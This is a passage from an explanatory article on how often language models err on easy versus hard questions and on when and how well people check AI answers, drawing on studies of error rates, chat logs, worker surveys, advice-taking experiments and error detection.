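|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
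| Finding the pair of numbers that sums to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a lookup table | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of nine special characters | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Completing a small sudoku | 25.0% |

A person needs little more than patience to count zeros or copy nine characters. These averages include small, cheap models, and the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts. The researchers also limited each answer, including reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and marked anything longer as wrong. A tedious count could exceed that limit, so the set-up may explain part of the failure. The researchers didn't test people on the same items.

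*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares models with people on 85 visual items of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. At their highest effort settings, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The test is small, with three people and five items of each kind, but a gap of 85 points is far too large to be due to chance. At least for this sort of looking and counting, models of 2026 fail at most of what nearly everyone can do.

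That matters for the teacher's worksheet, because she might type out her list of elements or upload a photograph of it. The cleaned tests of Vendrow and colleagues include three sets of logic questions, each with at least 191 questions, and o1 made no errors on any of them. One of those sets consists of counting objects described in words. The teacher sees the same easy question in the typed list and the photograph, but the model's chance of failing may be very different for the two.

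Some of the remaining errors occur in tasks that involve only text. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions, such as how many words to write. GPT-5 complied in 96.0% of cases, but its success rate fell to 88.0% when it had to comply with every one of a set of slightly reworded versions. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, the two figures were 83.1% and 40.0%. Users normally ask once, so the first figure is the relevant one for deciding how much to check. The lower second figure shows that a correct reply to one wording is weak evidence that the reply to the next will be correct.

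Language models also make errors on reading comprehension questions meant to be easy. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. With reasoning off, Claude got 0.8% of the easy questions about the simplest sentences wrong when the sentences described plausible events, and 4.6% when the events were implausible. With one more level of nesting, the rates were 11.6% and 18.2%. Claude did better with reasoning on. The designers labeled these questions easy, but people find nested sentences tiresome, so the figures for the simplest sentences are more relevant here.

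Whether the surviving errors come from trick questions depends partly on what counts as a trick. Vendrow and colleagues left out adversarial questions, which someone has reworked until a model fails, because ordinary users don't write them. They still found ordinary questions that particular models regularly got wrong. In one, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 pupils and each bus has 6 seats, so the school needs exactly 737 buses. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737 and then added one. Its explanation was that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time.

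Few people still use the models that had these faults. The pattern is more worrying than the individual cases, because a low average error rate on easy questions can hide a high rate on some ordinary kind of question. Lijo's rule works only if the next question resembles the ones before it. A user who has checked 225 easy answers and found no errors has learned little about how the model handles questions about buses if none of the 225 involved dividing things into groups.

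Irrelevant details are another borderline case, because examiners plant them on purpose but users also include them by accident. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added such details to problems from a graduate economics exam. They hurt performance most on the problems that the models themselves rated as easy. Except on the very hardest problems, the models' ratings were barely related to their success, so asking a model how hard it finds a question would not have helped much in deciding what to check. Graduate economics is not easy for most people, though, and the result doesn't show how often a stray detail spoils an answer to a simple question.

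### How well human difficulty predicts errors now

Even if easy errors persist, a user could be right to check hard answers first, provided that errors are common enough there. The Dutch puzzles allow a direct comparison, because three people attempted each one. van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of the three had solved them. Converted to error rates, their results for two OpenAI models are:

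| People who solved the puzzle | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 43 | 47 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68.2% | 54.6% | 37.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), no reasoning | 53.5% | 36.5% | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), maximum reasoning | 27.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

In every row, the error rate falls as more people solve the puzzle. The newest model, with reasoning, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, and missed 4.7% of those that all three solved. About half of its errors were on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, and about an eighth were on the 57 that everybody solved. If all the puzzles took equally long to check, someone looking for the model's errors would find them faster by starting with the puzzles that people find hard.

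The table also qualifies the finding that GPT-4 improved mostly on hard questions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, the error rate fell by nearly four fifths on the easiest group of puzzles and by three fifths on the hardest. The drop in percentage points was larger on the hardest group, at 41 compared with 17, but the easiest group's error rate started at 21.9% and so couldn't have fallen by 41 points. The easiest group's final error rate of 4.7% is equivalent to errors on fewer than three of its 57 puzzles. Only three people tried each puzzle, so some that all three solved will be harder than that result suggests.

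Much larger human samples exist for the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players form words from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested models on 58 of these puzzles. For each puzzle, they knew how many of 10,000 players had found each word. The rank correlation between how often players missed a word and how often a model did was 0.42 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and between 0.28 and 0.36 for the Qwen3 models. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so a user who knew exactly which words people find hard would have only a rough idea of which ones the model would miss.

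The models miss some words that almost everybody finds. On average, 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it in 94% of their attempts. Tuck and Verma hypothesise that the models favour letter sequences that look typical of English. Of the 39 model set-ups that they tested, 30 were Qwen3 models with at most 32 billion parameters. These lower the models' average, but they only partly explain the misses. "Data" came up in five puzzles, and about 12 of the 195 attempts to find it succeeded. Even if all of those successes had come from Claude and GPT-5-mini, those models would still have missed the word in about 33 of their 45 attempts.

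In these errors, the models omitted "data" but did not label it invalid. A person who reads a model's word list will see nothing wrong, since most of the words on it are correct. To notice that "data" is missing, she has to work on the puzzle herself.

How closely human and model difficulty match depends on the kind of task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compares seven sentence structures that people find confusing with simpler versions of the same sentences. Like people, most of the stronger models did worse on the confusing versions. People and models differed in which structures they found hardest, mainly because of garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first reading, as in "the horse raced past the barn fell". Relative to the other structures, these were harder for the models than for people. On one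 type of garden-path sentence, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so well on the confusing version that it no longer showed the human pattern.

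## Do people check less when a task seems easy?

An occasional error on an easy question does little harm if people check easy answers anyway. The physics teacher who didn't check hers is a hypothetical example. To find out whether real users behave like her, researchers would have to give people a language model and a mix of easy and hard questions, ask how hard each one seemed, let them choose whether to check the answers, and record every search, click and recalculation. They would also have to keep the stakes equal, since people may check hard answers only because more depends on them.

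No published study seems to do all of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds that they often leave out task difficulty. Some recent experiments log checking but vary something other than difficulty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged whether participants followed the model's links or searched the web themselves, but the difference between participants was how the model expressed doubt. Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, copying and switches to other windows while people worked with a model whose answers contained planted errors. They set the difficulty so that participants would need the model's help to finish in time, which left no easy tasks for comparison. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026) chose which parts of a model's answer to verify, but they had to spend all five of their "verification credits", so they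 couldn't skip checking altogether.

What remains is indirect evidence from chat logs, surveys and experiments on taking advice.

### What chat logs record

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what chatbot users wrote immediately after an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. They used two large collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one from people who had agreed to let researchers see their chats. A language model classified 368,644 replies as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it (for example, by offering a correction). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases.

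Biswas and Lin took the conversations with at least five such replies and picked out the tenth in which users checked or challenged the AI's answers most often. If topic made no difference, about 10% of the conversations on each topic would be in this group. The actual share was 14.0% for technical help, 12.4% for information seeking and 5.2% for writing.

Comparing hard technical work with easy writing can't show whether people check less when a task seems easy, because the topics differ in more than difficulty. Someone who asks for code often finds out within seconds that it doesn't run and comes back to complain, while a polite email has no right answer to compare it with. Biswas and Lin did not measure difficulty. Even combined, the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation predicted users' replies only a little better than chance, scoring 0.592 on a scale where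 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

The logs also leave out the behaviour that matters most for the worksheet, because Biswas and Lin could only study answers that users replied to. Their data don't include a teacher who copies the number of metals and closes the window, or one who copies it and then counts the metals herself. Clicks on sources and outside searches are missing too.

On the other hand, asking the model "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the question goes to the same system that produced the answer and may achieve little. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the participants who accepted many planted errors sometimes hesitated and asked the model a follow-up question, then adopted its answer anyway.

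Logs from programming tools are weak evidence that people watch harder work more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people were more likely to interrupt Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when the goal was more complex, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews. The figure covers 500,000 sessions. Users may have watched the simple jobs less closely, or they may have watched all jobs equally and found more to object to in the complex ones. Complex jobs may also take longer, which gives users more time to interrupt. A goal's complexity is also not the same as how hard it seems to the user.

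### What workers say they do

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a chat log. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use AI at work at least once a week for three real examples each of doing so, and kept 936 examples. For each example, the workers said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

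Workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Each additional point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of reporting it (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression), which would turn a 59% chance into about 42%. Each additional point of workers' confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds, and each additional point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output went with about 36% higher odds, though the evidence for these two results is much weaker.

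Workers who reported critical thinking could mean setting a clear goal or rewriting a prompt, as well as checking the output. But much of what they described was checking. In their comments, 125 workers mentioned testing the output against objective criteria, such as whether the code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources.

Lee and colleagues did not ask how hard the tasks were. Their closest measure is workers' confidence in doing a task without AI, since a task people are sure they can do will usually seem easy to them. Workers reported more critical thinking on tasks they felt able to do themselves, which appears to contradict the worry that people check less when a task seems easy.

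However, the regression compares tasks on which workers had the same confidence in the AI. People also expect AI to do better on tasks that seem easier to them, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with mathematics problems. In the survey, workers tended to report more critical thinking when they were more confident in themselves, and less when they were more confident in the AI. Suppose a worker is one point more confident in herself on a task that seems easier than another. By the survey's coefficients, she will report less critical thinking on the easier task if her confidence in the AI is more than 0.38 points higher (0.26 divided by 0.69). If her confidence in evaluating the answer is also one point higher, that threshold rises to 0.83 points.

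In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, expectations of ChatGPT changed about half as much with difficulty as expectations of people did. A value of half a point falls between the two break-even values. The studies used different scales and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with either more or less checking on easy tasks.

The workers' explanations are more direct. Of the 319, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI when explaining why they hadn't thought critically. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and wrote, "I knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty". The physics teacher's reasoning was almost the same. Lee and colleagues conclude that users often assume AI is competent at simple tasks, which can lead them to overestimate it.

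Another 55 workers said that the task was trivial, giving examples such as social media posts and meeting summaries. "Trivial" can mean that a task is easy or that nothing depends on it, and these examples could be both. Either way, stakes seem to matter a great deal to workers. The most common reason workers gave for thinking critically was to avoid bad consequences, which 116 mentioned. One pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional review because an error might have led to her suspension.

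Skipping the check on a trivial task may be sensible, but Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high get little practice and may do it worse when they need to. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, never checking easy answers could lower d, the chance of finding an error, on the hard ones. Lee and colleagues base this warning on older research into automation, and their survey doesn't test it.

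General attitudes to AI seem to matter less than confidence about a particular task. In the same survey, workers' overall trust in AI was not clearly related to whether they reported critical thinking. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. They found that students' confidence in working with an AI tool did not directly predict whether they said they had evaluated its output. Confident students had more practical experience with the tool, but that experience was linked to critical thinking only through how they divided the work with it and whether they reworked what it wrote. Akgun and Toker measured confidence in working with the tool in general, so their result doesn't contradict what Lee and colleagues found for single tasks.

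People give the same mixture of reasons when asked why they trust a model. In late 2024 and early 2025, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, open questions. About 11% of those who used language models said they consciously adapted their trust to the situation, for example at work or when making an important decision. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT with "important and complex questions", especially in areas that were new to them, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. That answer combines stakes, difficulty and lack of knowledge, so it doesn't show which of them makes the participant wary.

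The percentages are also uncertain. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. Someone who checks selectively will sometimes rely on an unchecked answer, so these figures don't strictly conflict with the 38% and 51%, but they show how much the result depends on who answers and how the question is worded.

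A small pilot study suggests that people can check hard answers more and still not check them enough. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, questioned 23 people at a German campus about how they solve problems. They took simple problems more or less straight to the AI. For complex ones, they consulted several sources and did more work on the AI's answer. Yet the researchers report that checking fell further short of what was needed as problems became more complex. The gap between how often participants believed the AI's solutions and how often those solutions were right reached 81 percentage points. With so few people and no statistical tests, the size of the gap means little.

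### Harder tasks can mean more reliance

Experiments on advice suggest that people don't reserve their scrutiny for hard tasks. In three online experiments published in 2021, before ChatGPT, a total of 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph. They then saw advice and could revise their estimate. The same advice was labeled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

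The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0% if they kept their own estimate to 100% if they fully adopted the advice. The photographs that the researchers had classed as hard also seemed hard to participants, who were less confident about them, took longer and made larger errors. In the simplest analysis of the first experiment, participants moved 15 percentage points further towards the advice on hard photographs than on easy ones. Difficulty increased this movement by 3.5 to 4 points more when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd, and this extra effect appeared in all three experiments.

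Most of the increase is therefore not specific to algorithms, since people lean more on any advice when they find a task hard. This can be perfectly rational. If a person's own estimate and the advice err independently and neither is biased, the best weight to put on the advice is

(own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²),

where each error is the typical size of the miss. Suppose both typically miss by 10 people on an easy photograph. The best weight is then 50%. If a hard photograph raises the person's own error to 40 but the algorithm's only to 20, the best weight rises to 80%. If it raises both to 40, the best weight stays at 50%. People who lean more on an algorithm as tasks get harder are acting as if difficulty hurts the algorithm less than it hurts them.

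In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, so people were right to follow it. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight when it came from the crowd and more than 14 points less when it came from the algorithm, so they weren't following advice blindly.

These results don't show whether people checked the algorithm's answer, because someone who recounts the people in the photograph and finds that the algorithm is right ends up with the same revised estimate as someone who accepts its number at once. Estimating the size of a crowd is also an unusual task. Earlier experiments of the same kind found either that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithmic advice or that people relied on algorithms less when tasks were harder.

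Evidence about other tasks is also mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that people who lack expertise tend to rely on AI too much, especially when tasks become more complex. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), by contrast, describes an experiment in which people's texts contained less AI-generated material as the tasks called for more higher-order thinking. Writers may have their own ideas about what to argue, which may give them a reason to write more of the text themselves, whereas a count from a photograph has only one correct answer.

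Overreliance can rise with task difficulty even if people don't check less. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who decide whether to defer to an AI. Their overreliance rate rises from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones, but it is only 0.16 on hard tasks if the AI is good. The simulated users follow programmed rules, so these results aren't evidence about people. They do illustrate that the AI's quality affects how many errors users accept, because an AI that is often wrong gives them more wrong answers to accept.

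### Two reasons not to check

People may skip the check on an easy task because they trust the answer, and on a hard one because they couldn't judge it anyway. Workers in Lee and colleagues' survey gave both reasons, with 83 mentioning trust and reliance and 58 saying they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. One said of unfamiliar translations or mathematics problems that "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer or not". Others, including one who used AI to compose legal letters, doubted their own ability so much that they accepted its output by default.

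Both reasons follow from the rule for when a check pays. On an easy task, p, the chance that the answer is wrong, seems close to zero. On a very hard one, d is close to zero and c, the cost of checking, is high. An example with invented numbers shows the result for a chemistry teacher who has never studied relativity and would lose 60 minutes to any missed error:

| | Counting the metals on a list | Balancing a chemical equation | Explaining why muons reach the ground |
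|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, as she sees it, that the answer is wrong | 1% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that her check would find the error | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Time for the check | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time the check would save | 0.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Does she check? | No | Yes | No |

She checks the moderately difficult task but not the easy one or the very hard one. If many users behave like this, checking first rises with difficulty and then falls. An experiment comparing easy tasks with moderate ones would find that people check harder tasks more, while one comparing moderate tasks with very hard ones would find that they check harder tasks less. A straight line fitted to all three levels might show no relationship.

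Given her beliefs, she is right in all three cases. Her decisions about what to check are mistaken only if one of her beliefs is wrong. If the model actually miscounts 5% of the time, checking the count would take 2 minutes and save her 2.9 on average, so she should check it.

The difference between trusting an answer and relying on it also helps reconcile the findings. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment doubted ChatGPT's answers more on hard problems, but they still expected it to outperform a person by about 35 percentage points on the hardest problems, compared with about 5 on the easiest. Someone with these beliefs has more reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer to a hard problem, but also more reason to prefer it to their own attempt.

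Which of these she acts on depends on what else she can do. Participants in the photograph experiments had to give a number, and their only alternative to the algorithm's estimate was their own poor guess. Outside the laboratory, people can ask an expert or decide not to use the answer at all. The participant who told Ryser and colleagues that they would never trust ChatGPT with important, complex questions may not ask it those questions, and so would have no answers to check.

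### Separating difficulty from stakes, confidence and effort

In everyday use, a hard task is often also an important one, one that the user feels unsure about, and one whose answer takes long to check. Any of these could change how much she checks, and the existing studies separate them only in part:

| | Difficulty | Stakes | Confidence in oneself | Effort of checking | Measure of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
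| Photograph experiments | Varied | Not varied | Recorded | Not varied | None, only how far people followed advice |
| Lee and colleagues | Not measured | In workers' comments | Rated | In workers' comments | Workers' own reports of critical thinking |
| Ryser and colleagues | In participants' comments | In participants' comments | In participants' comments | Not measured | Participants' own reports, mostly about trust |
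| Biswas and Lin | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Replies to the model |
| Liu and colleagues | Set so that people needed help | Not varied | Not varied | Different for each task | Clicks, edits and window switches |

Only the photograph experiments vary difficulty while keeping the rest of the task the same, and they don't measure checking. Lee and colleagues are the only ones to separate users' confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI, but they rely on what workers remember and choose to report. None of the five studies varies the stakes independently of difficulty. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that people report less critical thinking when they are confident in the AI. It is plausible that people check less just because a task seems easy, and some workers say they do, but nobody has shown this by recording what users do.

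The effect of effort is hard to isolate because the same property of a task can change how hard it is both to solve and to check. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, earlier experiments found that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was more worthwhile. It also cites evidence that the task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it, so surveys about trust may not show how much people check.

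Chat answers often leave users to find the sources themselves. Biswas and Lin detected phrases that invoke research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers they studied, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Their detector was sometimes wrong, and the first figure may be nearer 21% after correcting for its errors. Lack of time also discourages checking. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 workers said they had no time to think critically, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota to keep their job.

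An experiment could separate these influences by varying them independently. Participants would answer easy and hard questions for a small or large bonus if their final answer is correct, and checking would take either one click or several minutes of searching. To distinguish the two reasons for not checking, the researchers could tell some participants the model's true error rate and give others a worked solution they can follow. If people skip checking easy answers because they trust them too much, learning the true error rate should make them check more. If they skip checking hard answers because they can't judge them, the error rate should have little effect on how often they check, but the worked solution should have a large one.

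Many of the methods needed to study this already exist. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* logs links and searches, and *U-Lens* gives people a limited budget for checking. If participants could keep the value of credits they didn't spend, their choices would also show when they think an answer isn't worth checking.

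## Which wrong answers do people catch when they do check?

Checking an answer helps the physics teacher only if she catches the error. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, d is the chance that she notices an error when there is one. The worked example set d at 90% for answers that look easy and 30% for answers that look hard, but both figures are invented. Zhou and colleagues found that models from 2020 to 2023 made errors at almost every level of difficulty for humans, and they also studied how well people spot those errors.

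### Judging every answer

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most were not experts in the subjects. They saw language models' outputs on the five kinds of task (sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text transformations) and could mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure.

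The mistake that matters most here is a wrong answer judged correct, which Zhou and colleagues call "incorrect-to-correct" in some places and "correct-to-incorrect" in another. They asked whether this mistake is rare in any range of difficulty, either because the model seldom errs or because people notice when it does. If a model gets 5% of answers wrong and people notice four in five of the errors, then 1% of all answers are wrong answers judged correct. If it gets 40% wrong, people have to notice 39 in 40 errors to reach the same 1%.

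Such a safe range existed only for additions, where it covered just the easy ones, and for anagrams, where it was wider. For the other three kinds of task, people accepted too many wrong answers at every level of difficulty.

This is some evidence that people miss errors even on easy questions. The city questions add little to it, because most people would get even the easiest printed example wrong and so could hardly spot a model's error in it. The text transformations are a better test because they include tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address, which scores 39 out of 100 for human difficulty.

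People recognised that hard questions were difficult but did not reject answers to them more often, although more of those answers were wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people reject 20 of every 100 answers, whether the questions are easy or hard. If 10 of the easy answers are wrong, people could reject all of them, but if 60 of the hard answers are wrong, people will miss at least 40, however well they choose which to reject.

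Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of over-reliance. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release from the lead researchers' university, Universitat Politècnica de València, calls it overconfidence, because participants often judged wrong answers correct when they could have said they weren't sure. Another possibility is that people who can't judge an answer guess from how often such answers are right. Guessing that an answer is correct would be reasonable with a good model, and a wrong guess in a survey has little consequence for the participant. It would still be a poor guess on hard questions, which these models often got wrong.

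### How many errors got through

The Engadget news article *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that volunteers typically mistook roughly 10% to 40% of wrong answers for right ones. This range covers the whole study and isn't broken down by kind of task or difficulty, so it can't replace the invented values of d.

Taken at face value, the range means that people did not accept 60% to 90% of the wrong answers, though they may have marked some of these as unsure rather than incorrect. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models". The range alone doesn't support that sweeping conclusion, because a reviewer who stops most errors is useful even if some get through.

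The figure would mean that people missed more of the errors if it were a share of all answers rather than of wrong answers only. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often, among answers that weren't avoidant, people believe a wrong answer is correct. For a model that got half its answers wrong, a figure of 30% would mean that people missed 60% of the errors if it were a share of all answers, but 30% if it were a share of the wrong ones.

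Several outside researchers commented on the study's limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto pointed out that the participants weren't experts in the field. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, additions or geography. Pablo Haya Coll noted that the models dated from 2023. Their age matters less for the findings on human judgement than for those on error rates, because people haven't become better or worse at addition. But newer models may make fewer or different errors, and either change could affect how often people notice them.

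### Noticing an error and choosing to look for one

The study also can't show whether people check less when a question seems easy. Participants had to judge every answer, so the study measures how well they detect errors, not whether they would have chosen to check. The teacher could find nearly every miscount if she counted the metals herself, but she might never count them. Someone who accepted a wrong answer in an online survey might have opened an atlas if the answer had been going into their own guidebook.

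Participants in this study marked answers to somebody else's questions, but reports of the study tend to blur this. Engadget, for instance, says that people who prompt the more advanced chatbots are more likely to take their confident errors at face value, which is a claim about how users treat answers to their own questions. SiliconANGLE (2024) is closer to what happened, reporting that people who had to classify answers called inaccurate ones accurate a little too often.

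How much the teacher would gain by checking seems to depend heavily on the kind of task.

### Hard to solve but easy to check

The hardest anagram that Zhou and colleagues print is "elmtweoascnednkg", with a difficulty of 97. Few people would solve it, but if a model answers "acknowledgements", anyone can check in half a minute that the sixteen letters match. If it answers "acknowledgement", an "s" is left over. The checker can test either answer by comparing letters, without knowing how to solve the anagram.

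The surest way to check a long sum is to add it again, column by column, with as many chances to make a mistake as the first time. One of the printed examples adds a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one. The difficulty of checking would explain why additions were safe only when they were easy, whereas anagrams stayed safe over a wider range. This explanation is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues say only that both tasks are generally straightforward to verify.

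Even with a map, a person needs to do more work to confirm an answer to one of the city questions than to disprove it. Suppose a model names a city as the largest within 98 km of Altea, in Spain. She can disprove the answer by finding one bigger city within that distance, but to confirm it she has to rule out every other candidate. A wrong answer also looks just like a right one, since it is usually a real city in roughly the right place.

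These differences affect which answers are most worth checking. Suppose a model gets 2% of short anagrams and 40% of long ones wrong, and that checking a short one takes 6 seconds and a long one 30. If checks catch 95% of the errors in both, a minute of checking catches about 0.19 errors among the short anagrams and 0.76 among the long ones, so a user is right to check the hard-looking anagrams first. But this habit works badly for questions where d falls sharply as difficulty rises, as it would for the teacher who can't follow the relativity.

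### Easy to do but hard to check

Conversely, an error in an easy task can be hard to catch. A doctor who has just heard a patient mention an allergy to an antibiotic can easily write it down. If an AI system drafts the note instead and leaves the allergy out, a colleague who reads the draft will see no sign of the omission, and every sentence may be true. She can notice it only if she knows what the patient said, which she can't work out from her medical training.

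*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published rates at which human reviewers detect errors of this general sort. The rates range from about 25% to 92%, but the tasks differed, and only some reviewers could consult the source. In the one comparison where physicians reviewed without the source, they caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted, which is worse than the range reported for the mostly non-expert participants judging sums and anagrams. The higher rates come from easier tasks as well as better access to the source, so the comparison doesn't show how much the source alone would have helped.

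The work's own experiments used AI reviewers rather than people, but they isolate the effect of omission more cleanly. The researchers made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error, and had language models score them. They then calculated how often the faulty note scored lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The best of eight simple set-ups reached 94% when the error was something added or altered, but only 63% when something was missing.

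More reasoning helped somewhat, but breaking the task into steps helped more. On a smaller set of notes, a reviewer simply told to check for completeness scored 57% on omissions, and 67% when it could reason at length first. A system that listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether the note contained each one, rather than searching for omissions directly, scored 79%.

Even this overstates how well such a reviewer would do in practice, where it has no complete version of the note for comparison. When judging single notes, the best method caught 37% of those with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. These percentages can't be used to estimate how well people would do, but human readers face much the same obstacle because an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves nothing on the page for them to doubt.

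People may also disagree about whether an omission is an error at all. In a companion survey of real AI-written notes, the share containing something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. A detection rate for omissions therefore means little without the standard used to count them.

Omissions also happen outside medicine, as with the models that left "data" out of their Spelling Bee lists. The teacher would face the same problem if she asked for a list of the metals instead of a count. She could see at a glance that everything on the list is a metal, but she would have to go back through all thirty elements to find out whether one is missing. The question is as easy as before, but the quick check doesn't catch omissions, which are the errors she should worry about.

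### When errors are rare

So far, d has depended on the task, the checker and the kind of error. It may also depend on how often errors occur, because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. This low-prevalence effect is well documented among people who read medical scans or screen airport baggage.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew before each block of pictures what proportion would be cancerous. In the second experiment, with 57 students, that proportion was 10%, 50% or 90%. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1%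 of the cancerous ones.

Combining several people's verdicts didn't solve this. For each picture, the researchers drew seven students' verdicts at random and took the majority. In most conditions, the majority was more accurate than a single student, but at 10% it missed even more of the cancerous cells. When each person is more likely than not to miss something, the majority tends to miss it too.

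Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They kept the proportion of cancerous cells at 20% among the pictures that needed labelling. They mixed in other pictures on which people received feedback, and varied the proportion of cancerous cells among those. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells that needed labelling when half the feedback pictures were cancerous than when 20% were.

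A sensible reviewer would show some of this effect. Suppose an odd phrase turns up in 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer with the phrase has an 86% chance of being wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 11%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the answer in the first case and accept it in the second, although she will then miss every error whose only sign is the phrase. That is a fault if a missed error does enough harm to make an 11% chance worth looking into.

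There can also be good reason to look for less time. With the costs in Lijo's main example, the ideal checker leaves errors in 0.85% of answers, unless errors are rarer than that to begin with. The rarer they are, the larger the share of them she misses:

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Best checking time | Share of the errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 4% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 17% |
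| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% |
| Below 0.85% | None | 100% |

So a high miss rate among rare errors doesn't prove carelessness, just as a missed signal doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Stopping a search early is a less likely explanation for the students' misses, because each picture showed a cell and there was little to search. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect to systematic biases in how people evaluate what they see and how they respond to it.

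None of these experiments involved AI answers, so applying the effect to them is an inference. The nearest test is Lijo's experiment, in which a misinformed AI reviewer let more wrong figures through entirely because it looked up fewer of them. Because the reviewer wasn't human and the change was in how many figures it checked, the result doesn't show that a person who reads every answer carefully would overlook more errors after a long run of correct ones.

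If the effect does carry over, people will miss more errors on easy questions, where errors should be simplest to spot. Strong models get few easy questions wrong, so a user may read dozens of correct answers before she sees an incorrect one. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues probably saw wrong answers much more often, since the models were older and made many errors. Users of a better model could therefore miss a larger share of errors than those participants did, at least for answers of the same kind.

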